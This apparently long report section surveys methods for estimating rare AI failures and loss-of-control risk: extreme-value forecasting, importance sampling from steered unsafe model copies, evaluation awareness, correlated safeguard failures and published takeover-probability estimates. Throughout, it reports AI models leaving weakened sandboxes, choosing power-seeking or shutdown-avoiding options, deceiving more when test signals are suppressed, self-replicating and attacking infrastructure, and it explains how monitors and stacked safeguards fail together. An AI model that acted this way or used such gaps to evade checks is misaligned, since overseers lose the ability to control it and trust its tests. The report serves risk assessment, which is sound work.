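A test with no failures can still be informative, because some queries come closer to failure than others. A model may refuse two requests in a test even though it would comply with one of them once in 10,000 tries and with the other once in a trillion. Researchers who measure these probabilities, and not only whether the model refused, can try to predict failures across far more queries.

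### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such predictions in five steps:

1. For each test query, measure the probability *p* that the model's answer shows the behavior.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities, because much of the danger in a large deployment comes from queries like these.
3. Convert each *p* into a score that rises with it, ψ = −log(−log *p*).
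4. Fit a straight line, log(1/*n*) = *a*ψ + *b*, where ψ is the score that one query in *n* exceeds.
5. Extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about record values, such as the highest flood in a century. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises.

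The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies log *p* by a fixed factor. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴, the factor is one half, and the method predicts 10⁻² for the riskiest in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. So even though a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no harmful answer, the method would predict from it that a deployment 100 times larger will include a query with a one in ten chance of producing one.

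The researchers tried the method on two kinds of behavior. For the first, another AI model wrote queries meant to get four Claude models to reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For the second, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts (standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job). Each question had two answers, one of which was a misaligned action, such as gaining power, avoiding shutdown or moving the model's weights elsewhere.

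Most forecasts used 100 to 1,000 test queries to predict the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The table gives average errors as factors, so an error of 10 means forecasts were typically ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

| What the researchers forecast | Error of the extreme-value method | Error of the simpler method |
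|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest query about a dangerous substance | 47 | 235 |
| Share of such queries above a set probability | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 19 | 330 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 11 | 13,000 |
| Probability for the riskiest system prompt, when none in the test exceeded 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |

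The extreme-value method did better throughout, but its average error, a factor of 47, is large. For the riskiest query, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that share and the average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Its forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Low forecasts matter because they give false reassurance.

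In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues also measured something narrower than harm, the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence. Calculating this takes a single pass through the model, but a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale word. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its tries.

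The results on misaligned actions are closer to loss of control, but the model only chose between two written options. It may choose differently when it has real tools and a task to finish.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, since the line would only have to be somewhat longer. But going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

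### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring each query's probability can take a lot of computation. To estimate the frequency of an answer that appears once in 10,000 tries, researchers would need tens of thousands of answers to that one query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation with importance sampling. They make an unsafe copy of the model that often gives harmful answers, draw answers from the copy, and correct for the difference between the two models.

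Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Harmless answers count as zero. The estimate is the average over all *k* answers:

P(harmful) ≈ (sum of the weights of the harmful answers) / *k*

Suppose the original gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives it half the time. Each time the copy gives this answer, it gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the copy gives it 250 times in 500 tries, the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the original's actual rate. With 500 answers from the original, the researchers would have had a 95% chance of never seeing the harmful answer.

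To make the copy, Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activity as it runs. If they add too much, the copy gives answers that the original almost never would, and the estimate becomes unreliable. So they blend the copy with the original, or let the original take over after the first part of an answer. They search for the combination that gives the steadiest estimates.

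The researchers tested five small models on 313 harmful requests. The estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

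Small changes in wording also affected the risk. Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 19% for the most effective of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that other wordings of the same request are safe.

Angell and colleagues then used estimates for some queries to predict the risk from others. If a share *F* of the test queries have a probability of harm no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds the threshold is

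1 − *F*ⁿ

The predictions were accurate, but this was an easy check of the method. The researchers randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded queries to the test set and the other 70% to the simulated deployment, so the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test set. If they assigned the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, nearly every original question also had versions in both sets.

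The method needs access to the model's weights, so an outside assessor could use it only with the developer's help. It also covered only models that answer a single query without reasoning first.

### Estimating the risk without finding a bad input

Some failures may be so rare that no practical test would include an input that triggers them. A model with hidden harmful aims might behave well whenever it detects a possible test, and be wrong about whether it is being tested only once in a trillion inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of such failures from the model's internal structure.

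The proposal needs a detector that classifies actions as catastrophic or not. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only if 20 internal features of the model are active at once. If each feature is active for one input in 100, and they are independent, researchers could calculate that the chance of an alarm is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without ever observing one.

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones. In one version of the proposal, researchers describe the range of possible inputs with a bell curve in many dimensions. They calculate approximately how each successive layer of the model and the detector changes that curve, then use the final curve to estimate the probability of an alarm.

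This version fails because it describes one layer at a time. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next calculates it again and compares the two results. The results always agree, but the method keeps no record of where the first one came from, so it treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. Such errors can be enormous for a rare event that depends on many related features.

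In experiments up to the time of writing, the Alignment Research Center's methods had not outperformed importance sampling. The center also does not know how to build a good detector of catastrophic actions. It suggests giving a weaker, trusted model extra time to check each action, but a more capable model might find catastrophic actions that the weaker one could not recognize. The estimated risk would then be too low even if the mathematics were perfect.

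The researchers hope only to distinguish a model that sometimes deliberately chooses catastrophe from one that never does. They think an exact probability is probably impossible to calculate for models in general, but the probabilities for these two models could differ so much that even a rough estimate would separate them.

### Applying the methods to an agent that works for hours

Forecasts from tests work best when future inputs resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume this resemblance, and suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release. That may be reasonable for a chatbot with a stable set of users, but an agent's later inputs depend on what it has already done and on what other people and agents have done around it. The agents at OpenAI read messages and attack instructions that did not exist when their runs began, so no sample of starting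 prompts could have represented those inputs.

The test must also be large enough that its ten highest values show how the rarest cases behave. It may well be too small when failures come from a rare kind of situation. Suppose one run in 50,000 accidentally has an internet connection, and the agent misuses it 10% of the time. A test of 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of including no such connection. The line fitted to those runs would not account for this risk, but a deployment of a million runs would include about 20 open connections and about two failures.

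A larger test quickly becomes impractical. Running 1,000 situations 100 times each, at ten hours a run, would take a million hours of agent time. Even then, a situation with a failure rate well below 1% would usually produce no failures in its 100 runs, so researchers could not tell how close to zero the rate was.

Importance sampling would need fewer runs, but its weights become unstable over a long run. Angell and colleagues show that the weight for a conversation is the product of the weights for its turns. If the average squared weight grew by only 1% per step, an estimate for a 1,000-step run would need about 21,000 times as many samples. Runs can be that long, since Claude Mythos 5 took more than 1,000 actions just to look for an email address. Researchers could steer only the first few steps, as Angell and colleagues do with the first part of an answer, but this would help little if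 the agent makes its harmful decision on the second day of a run.

Both sampling methods also judge each answer separately. That works for a recipe for poison gas, which is harmful by itself. In an agent's run, opening an email account and publishing a software package may each be ordinary, and only the reason for doing them makes them part of an attack. A judge would have to read most of the run to find that reason. Adding up risks across runs is also harder, because the usual calculation treats failures as independent, and agents can influence each other. In the attack on Hugging Face, one posted discovery led hundreds of agents to join.

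A more promising approach is to treat points within a run as the queries. Anthropic's resampling experiments measured this kind of probability by repeatedly restarting agents from a chosen action, but they used transcripts that had already gone wrong. Developers could instead restart agents from a random sample of ordinary runs, record how close each came to exceeding its limits, and apply the extreme-value method to the results. They would still have to decide which actions count as failures, and the forecast would not cover situations missing from the sample.

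### When the model suspects a test

All these methods estimate how a model behaves in the test. The result may not carry over to deployment if the model behaves differently when it suspects that it is being tested. This suspicion, whether right or wrong, is called evaluation awareness. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases.

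A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measurement that comes closer to the effect on behavior. During its own audits, Anthropic used tools that read each model's internal activity, and another AI model scored how strongly awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for such a connection in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

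cheema objects that these figures show neither how large the effect was nor whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. A model that recognizes every test but behaves the same everywhere would be no problem for estimating risk. A model that recognizes half of them and behaves well only in those would be a serious one.

The uncertainty affects some of the most encouraging recent results. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded whether models used credentials or files from outside it.

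| Model | Share of scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% is large, but the difference between the two newer models is probably meaningless, since distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% with any confidence would take roughly 60,000 scenarios per model. These rates are for situations in which a way out is open, so a company has to combine them with how often its own agents will be in such situations. If Mythos 5.2 failed independently at the measured rate, it would have an even chance of failing at least once in 22 such situations.

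Awareness can distort these rates because a test mixes two kinds of runs. If the model suspects a test in a share *s* of them, then

measured rate = *s* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *s*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose, for illustration, that the 96% from the British test also applied to the sandbox test, so that the model was unsuspecting in only 4% of the scenarios. The failure rate in those scenarios could then be anywhere from zero, if none of the failures occurred in them, to about 78% (3.1 / 4), if all of them did. The measured 3.1% is therefore very weak evidence about a deployment in which the model rarely suspects a test.

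A model may misbehave less often in tests than in deployment, because it may behave well when it thinks it is being graded. Anthropic found that deceptive behavior increased in one of its Mythos models when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested.

Awareness can also raise the measured rate, because a model that sincerely believes its targets are simulated might behave better with real people. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's reasons for believing its targets were simulated were often invalid.

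When Anthropic added signs that the network was real, Mythos 5 expressed far more doubt that it was in a simulation but uploaded its package about as often as before. That experiment covers only one decision by one model. Developers could run the same comparison across a set of tests, changing only the evidence that the situation is real, and publish the rates with and without it. This would answer much of cheema's objection and might help settle the dispute that XenoSpectrum describes over why newer models behave better.

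A model can also suspect that it is being tested when its actions are affecting the real world, as in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. So *s* is not zero in a deployment, and it probably depends on how closely the work resembles the model's training.

Mythos 5's results allow a rough comparison between a test and the real world. According to Anthropic, it overstepped its limits in 21% of runs in the British security challenge, which was connected to the internet. This is about half its rate in the weakened sandbox. The two tests counted different acts in different situations, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

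Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behavior about level with that of Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all other earlier Claude models. It rated Sonnet 5 below recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment. Yet in the later simulation of the real incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful far more often than Sonnet 5. A general assessment can average over many kinds of behavior and miss a serious weakness in one of them. Evaluation awareness may also have contributed to the difference, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested, and that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

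### The quality of the evidence behind the tests

Whether results carry over is also the main weakness in the wider research on loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help a power-seeking system escape control. Three of the researchers rated each study on three kinds of validity:

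- **Construct validity**: whether the study measures the property it claims to measure. A model that repeats a story about deception from its training data, for example, may not be deceiving anyone.
- **Content validity**: whether the study covers the whole property or only a convenient part of it.
- **External validity**: whether the results apply outside the experiment. Evaluation awareness is one reason they might not.

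Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient". A single "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence speculative. A study with mostly "caution" ratings made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, and one with mostly "reasonable" ratings made it highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on what the study found. The researchers then combined the results for each property.

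| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Agency (acting independently toward goals) | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization (learning a goal that fits only the training situations) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible |

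Uuk and colleagues summarize the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". None of the studies had high external validity.

Some of the verdicts are out of date. The search for studies ended in August 2025, so it missed the experiments by Air and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.6 usually installed a working copy of another model. The verdict on situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to recognize tests, also fits poorly with the British result for Mythos 5.2. Uuk and colleagues say this verdict was unusually sensitive to how they scored the studies. More lenient scoring could change it to weakly plausible, and stricter scoring would change it to highly implausible.

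"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean "unlikely". For example, an excellent study could show beyond doubt that a model tries to copy itself once in ten million runs, which would make the property highly plausible but very rare. A model might also deceive its users every day, but the evidence would be speculative if the only study of it used an unrealistic setting.

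The eight verdicts cannot be multiplied into a probability because, as Uuk and colleagues explain, nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. Researchers have identified these properties as contributing to loss of control, but they do not know whether having all of them would be enough to cause it. The review also leaves out passive loss of control.

The rating method has its own weaknesses. The line between "caution" and "insufficient" is subjective. The raters' judgments were also not fully independent, because they used AI-generated lists of possible problems. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking results, but they note that even these studies produced nothing stronger than "weakly plausible".

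Better studies could fix some of these problems, but there may be a limit to how much external validity can improve. The most realistic test of whether an agent can spread beyond anyone's control would be to let it try on the open internet, which no responsible researcher would do. Uuk and colleagues recommend more realistic closed environments, together with monitoring and incident reports after release. They add that people might not detect the most severe failures or be able to recover from them.

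## Which assumptions move the estimate

A harmful attempt by an agent is only the first step toward a loss of control. Safeguards also have to fail, people have to notice too late, and the effect has to be one they cannot reverse. One way to estimate the risk of a deployment is to multiply the probabilities of these four steps:

P(irreversible loss of control) = P(harmful attempt) × P(safeguards fail) × P(nobody notices in time) × P(people cannot reverse it)

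Each probability after the first applies only to cases in which all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Harmful attempt | Measured in tests: agents overstepped in 8% of runs in the British security challenge, and Claude Mythos 5.2 left a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios |
| Safeguards fail | Few measurements, partly because some safeguards were off in the best-known incidents |
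| Nobody notices in time | A few cases: OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes in September 2026, but OpenAI took nine days to connect the July attack with its own agents, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident |
| People cannot reverse it | No known case |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. Even if ten independent incidents had all been reversible, the share of irreversible ones could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

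*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that each step needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not support the whole chain. The steps also affect one another. Suppose safeguards fail to stop 10% of harmful attempts, and monitors miss 10% of all attempts. Multiplying these rates implies that 1% of harmful attempts get past both. But the attempts that get past the safeguards may be the stealthiest ones. If monitors miss 60% of those, 6% get past both.

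A chain that begins with a harmful attempt also leaves out passive loss of control, which needs a separate chain. The total risk has to include both.

### Runs that share one unknown failure rate

Suppose a company plans a million runs and knows that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure. The chance of at least one failure is 63%. Now suppose the company does not know the rate. It thinks there is a 10% chance that the model fails on average once in 100,000 runs and a 90% chance that it never fails. The average rate is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure falls to about 10%.

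| | Known rate | Unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected failures in a million runs | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 10% |
| Average number of failures, if there are any | 1.6 | 10 |
| Chance of a failure in the next million runs, after a million clean ones | 63% | 1 in 200,000 |

If a single failure would be irreversible, the company should prefer the situation with the unknown failure rate, but an insurer might not. If ten customers each make a million runs at the known rate, about six will have a failure. With the unknown rate, there is a 10% chance that all ten will. Insuring more customers would not spread that risk, because they all use the same model.

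The last row of the table uses Bayes' rule, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends for combining expert judgment with test results. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing a million runs without a failure. A million clean runs would therefore nearly rule out the bad case, and 100,000 would lower its probability from 10% to about 4%.

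This reasoning fails if the bad model misbehaves only when it could succeed. Suppose such an opportunity comes up once in ten million runs. A million runs would probably contain none, so a clean record would lower the probability of the bad case only from 10% to 9.1%. If the model can also recognize staged opportunities, adding them to the tests may not help much. How much a clean record lowers the estimate therefore depends on an assumption about why the model would fail, which the record cannot test.

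### Safeguards that share a fault

Companies usually put several safeguards around an agent, such as a sandbox, a filter on its actions and a monitor. If three safeguards each fail independently 10% of the time, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. But a single fault can defeat all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If that happens in one attempt out of 20, the safeguards fail together about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often, even if each still fails only 10% of the time overall.

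Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards gives the chance that they all fail only if the failures are independent. Each of the 2026 incidents that IST reviewed lacked full filtering, live monitoring and isolation from the internet, because people had set up the tests in a way that weakened all three. Multiplying the three failure rates would therefore have badly underestimated the risk. Safeguards can also fail together because a monitor built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same things, or because an agent with administrator access may be able to disable several of them at once.

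*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same idea to AI safety methods. If the methods tend to fail in the same circumstances, a catastrophe is much more likely than if they failed independently. Adding a mediocre method with different weaknesses can therefore reduce the risk more than adding a good one with the same weaknesses.

For example, adding a fourth safeguard that fails 10% of the time and shares the common fault of the three above would leave the joint failure rate at about 5%. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the others, would lower it to 1.5%.

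A company can look for shared faults by testing its safeguards together. If all three failed together in 5% of attacks, a test of 60 staged attacks would have a 95% chance of producing at least one joint failure. Testing each safeguard separately would show only their individual 10% failure rates, however many tests the company ran. The joint test has to use the real setup because a simplified test environment might not contain the shared fault.

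### Systems that change

Even a well-measured failure rate applies only to the system that was tested. Suppose three million runs without a failure show that a model's failure rate is probably below one in a million. The company then replaces the model, and there is a 5% chance that the new system has a failure rate 100 times that limit. The expected failure rate could now be about six in a million, mostly because of that 5% chance. With four such replacements a year, the chance that at least one produces a system that failure-prone is about 19%.

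Changes of this size happen. Judging by OpenAI's tests, running its models without ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software can make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times as likely. A new model can also be much safer than the last one. Mythos 5 often tried to leave its sandbox in one test, and Mythos 5.1 was much safer in the same test.

When an agent gains new permissions, the company has to restart its count of runs for the risks they add. For example, runs from before an agent had access to a payment account gave it no chance to make unauthorized payments, so they can't be used to estimate that risk.

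### A published estimate of 12.8%

A preprint from June 2026 estimates a 12.8% probability that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The forecast covers the whole world, but it depends on the same kind of multiplication as a chain of probabilities for one deployment.

The researchers listed six threats and assigned two or three barriers to each. They multiplied the probability of each threat by the probabilities that its barriers fail, and added up the six results. For a model that deceives its developers, for example, they started with a 20% probability. They assumed that training the model to accept correction fails 60% of the time, monitoring 50% and other alignment techniques 45%. The result for this threat is 20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%.

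The inputs are judgments, and many are only loosely connected to the works the researchers cite. In the preprint's notes, the researchers often write that there was "no direct quote" for a figure. The 60% failure rate for sandboxes, for instance, is based partly on informal games in which a person playing an AI tried to talk another person into releasing it. The researchers point out that their result agrees with expert estimates, but this agreement is partly circular because some inputs derive from experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI.

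The way the simulation draws its inputs explains the narrow interval better than the robustness of the result, which they also infer from it. In each of 1,000 rounds, a computer drew 23 inputs separately, each from a fairly small range, so high draws tended to cancel low ones. If the experts were all too optimistic or all too pessimistic, their errors would not cancel.

| Version of the model | Probability of losing control |
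|---|---|
| As published | 12.8% |
| Alignment techniques at their strongest or weakest | 11.5% or 14.1% |
| All six threats at their least or most likely | 8.2% or 17.9% |
| Every input at its lowest or highest value | 4.3% or 30% |
| All the barriers against a threat fail together | About 38% |

The first three rows are the researchers' own results, and the last two follow from their inputs. In the last row, the most reliable barrier against each threat fails as often as before, but whenever it fails, the others fail too. This case is extreme, but it shows that assuming barriers fail independently affects the result more than anything the researchers varied. They acknowledge that correlated failures could raise the risk, but their model omits them. Alignment techniques appear as a barrier against three of the six threats, so a single weakness in those techniques could affect all three.

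### How averaging changes the answer

An essay written for a 2022 forecasting contest used one survey to produce two estimates of the chance that an AI system permanently takes power from humanity: 18.7% and 1.6%. Its author asked 42 people how likely they thought each of six steps toward that outcome was. Combining the typical answers gave 18.7%. The author then drew one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Summarized in a different way, the 5,000 products gave 1.6%.

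The random draws produce many low results because one low answer can lower a product more than one high answer can raise it. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Changing one step to 10% lowers the product to 0.8%, while changing it to 100% raises the product only to 7.8%. The risk was below 3% in about half of the simulations and 50% or more in about 5% of them.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to a few very high results than an ordinary average does. The ordinary average stayed close to the 15% the contest's organizers had used. For a decision about a single event, the ordinary average is usually the right choice. If a company thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, it faces a 25.5% chance of the event, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean of the odds would understate that chance as 9%.

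The random draws also separate answers from the same expert that may belong together. Suppose one expert gives 90% for each of three steps and another gives 10%. Multiplying each expert's own answers gives 73% and 0.1%, which average about 37%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 12.5%, because it creates many combinations that neither expert believes.

The essay's more lasting point is that an average can hide two very different situations, and finding out which one we are in may be more useful than the average itself. In the survey, one of the questions that best separated low-risk from high-risk combinations was whether people could still contain an AI system that had gained substantial resources. Self-described experts put the chance that containment would fail at about 75%, while other respondents put it at about 50%.

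### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in other industries have long had to estimate the probability of disasters that have rarely or never happened. Their main method, probabilistic risk assessment, became prominent during the Apollo space program. In a nuclear plant, assessors map the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core, find failure rates for the relevant pumps, valves and power supplies, and combine those rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) notes that some aviation standards require the probability of catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour.

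This method does not apply directly to AI. A neural network has no components with known failure rates, such as pumps or valves, and an agent can find a path to failure that nobody has mapped, as OpenAI's agents did when they used a store of software packages as a message board. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

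Their version starts by listing the system's capabilities, its specialized knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, assessors ask what could go wrong if it alone reached its highest plausible level. They then trace pathways from the system to the harm and back. In the PocketOS case, working forward from an agent that can read files leads to the unprotected token and then to the live database. Working backward from a deleted database leads to everything that had permission to delete it, including the token.

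Finally, the assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway and record their evidence and assumptions. They use bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten, because the data cannot support exact figures. Wisakanto and colleagues favor what they call "a mediocre answer to the right question", which means covering many risks roughly rather than a few precisely.

The bands show the uncertainty, but it grows quickly when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. If each of the four steps at the start of this section has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. Narrowing any one band to a single value would reduce the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates from 10,000 to 1,000.

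Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a way to turn each pathway into a score. They describe a failure as a path through seven layers of a system, such as its sensors, data, computation and timing, and then calculate:

risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / *K*

The top line covers how often a threat arises, whether it can reach the system, how easily it succeeds, how bad the final result is and how far the damage spreads. *K* measures how well the controls work:

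*K* = P(catastrophe under baseline controls) / P(catastrophe under the controls in question)

Karim and colleagues calculate *K* with a Markov model, in which the system moves at set rates between states such as safe, compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic. In their example of a warehouse robot with a sensor fault, the probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 51% and *K* is 1.53, so the baseline probability must be about 77%. They add a separate penalty for time the system spends in a degraded state that no one can see. This penalty fits the third step of the chain well.

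The model improves on an informal score because a control counts only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe on the path in question. But the result is only as good as the rates in the model. The robot's final score of about 2.6 million has no unit, and Karim and colleagues say their scores are for comparison only. They also warn against multiplying the effects of controls that overlap. The three safeguards discussed earlier would have a *K* of 1,000 if they were independent, but their shared fault reduces *K* to about 20.

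### Why experts disagree

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in an interview that the risk of AI systems taking over in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thought it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

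A week earlier, Christiano had opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems that pursue goals would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who organizes the lectures, also gave a stark warning (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the risk as near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so the higher figure reflects the assumption that companies take no such steps, a risk that rises over time, or both.

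Christiano also gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if development does not slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his two figures imply roughly a 30% chance of a takeover once it exists. This calculation is rough because only the one-in-three figure, not the 10% figure, is conditional on no slowdown.

Much of the disagreement between experts concerns the first of these two factors. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, with AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. If both accepted a 30% chance of takeover afterward, their overall estimates of takeover would be about 6% and more than 15%. They also disagree about how well such systems would treat people, and how much it matters that present systems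 mostly behave well.

Bengio and colleagues trace the wider disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Some skeptics think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities. Others think monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

The events of 2026 have weakened the first reason more than the second. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for long periods or reliably complete key steps of copying themselves. By the summer, agents had worked on attacks for more than ten hours at a time, and Claude Opus 4.6 had usually installed a working copy of another model in a laboratory test. The record on monitoring is mixed. OpenAI's monitoring caught one escape within minutes, but the company had missed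 an attack that lasted for days.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, highly publicized failure. Christiano made his estimate after a summer of break-ins, but Constantin reports that he gave other reasons for changing his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. These results are evidence of greater ability, but not much evidence of whether AI systems would try to take over.

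None of these forecasts gives the risk of a particular deployment. Suppose the worldwide risk were 10% in a year, and nine tenths of it came equally from ten deployments inside AI companies. Each of those would have a risk of about 0.9%. If ten million other deployments shared the rest equally, each would have a risk of one in a billion. Dividing the 10% equally among all the deployments would give each about one in 100 million, which is ten times too high for a typical customer's deployment and nearly a million times too low for one of the ten inside AI companies.

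### Whether to put a number on the risk

Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability of catastrophe because many of the pathways they study depend on abilities that no system has yet shown. They also reject a single formula for all the pathways because the relevant factors differ from one to another.

People can also drop an estimate's conditions when they repeat it. Christiano was giving an order of magnitude when he said the risk was "more like" 10% than 1%. In Constantin's headline this became "about 10%", which sounds like a measurement. The June preprint's estimate of 12.8% has a decimal place and a narrow interval, which make it look far more precise than its inputs justify. A low figure with this false precision could persuade a company to deploy a system that it would otherwise have examined more closely.

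The main argument for numbers is that people who decide whether to deploy an agent already judge its risk, and words make that judgment hard to check. One person may call a 1% risk "low" while another reserves the word for one in a million. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that written estimates also let others see and challenge the assumptions behind them. The flaw in the 12.8% estimate could be found only because the researchers published every input.

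Numerical estimates seem easier to justify for a single deployment than for the fate of the world. A company can measure how often its agent oversteps, test its safeguards together and time its staff's responses. It can then use a wide range for the step without data, and state the period, model and permissions the estimate covers.

A very wide range can be enough for a decision. Suppose a company estimates that a deployment's risk is between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 a year. If the company accepts a risk of one in 1,000 a year, the whole range is acceptable, provided the estimate allows for shared faults. If it accepts only one in a million, part of the range is too high, and the company should measure the step whose uncertainty contributes most to the range before deciding.

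## How companies, outside assessors and regulators judge a deployment

Companies usually have to decide about a deployment before anyone can estimate its risk to within a factor of ten. Instead of a number, they and their outside assessors rely on arguments about what an agent could do, what it might try and what would stop it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses this approach to assess whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could have started a rogue deployment, one without human knowledge or permission.

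### Means, motive and opportunity

During the four weeks ending March 16, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also explained how they used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful things agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

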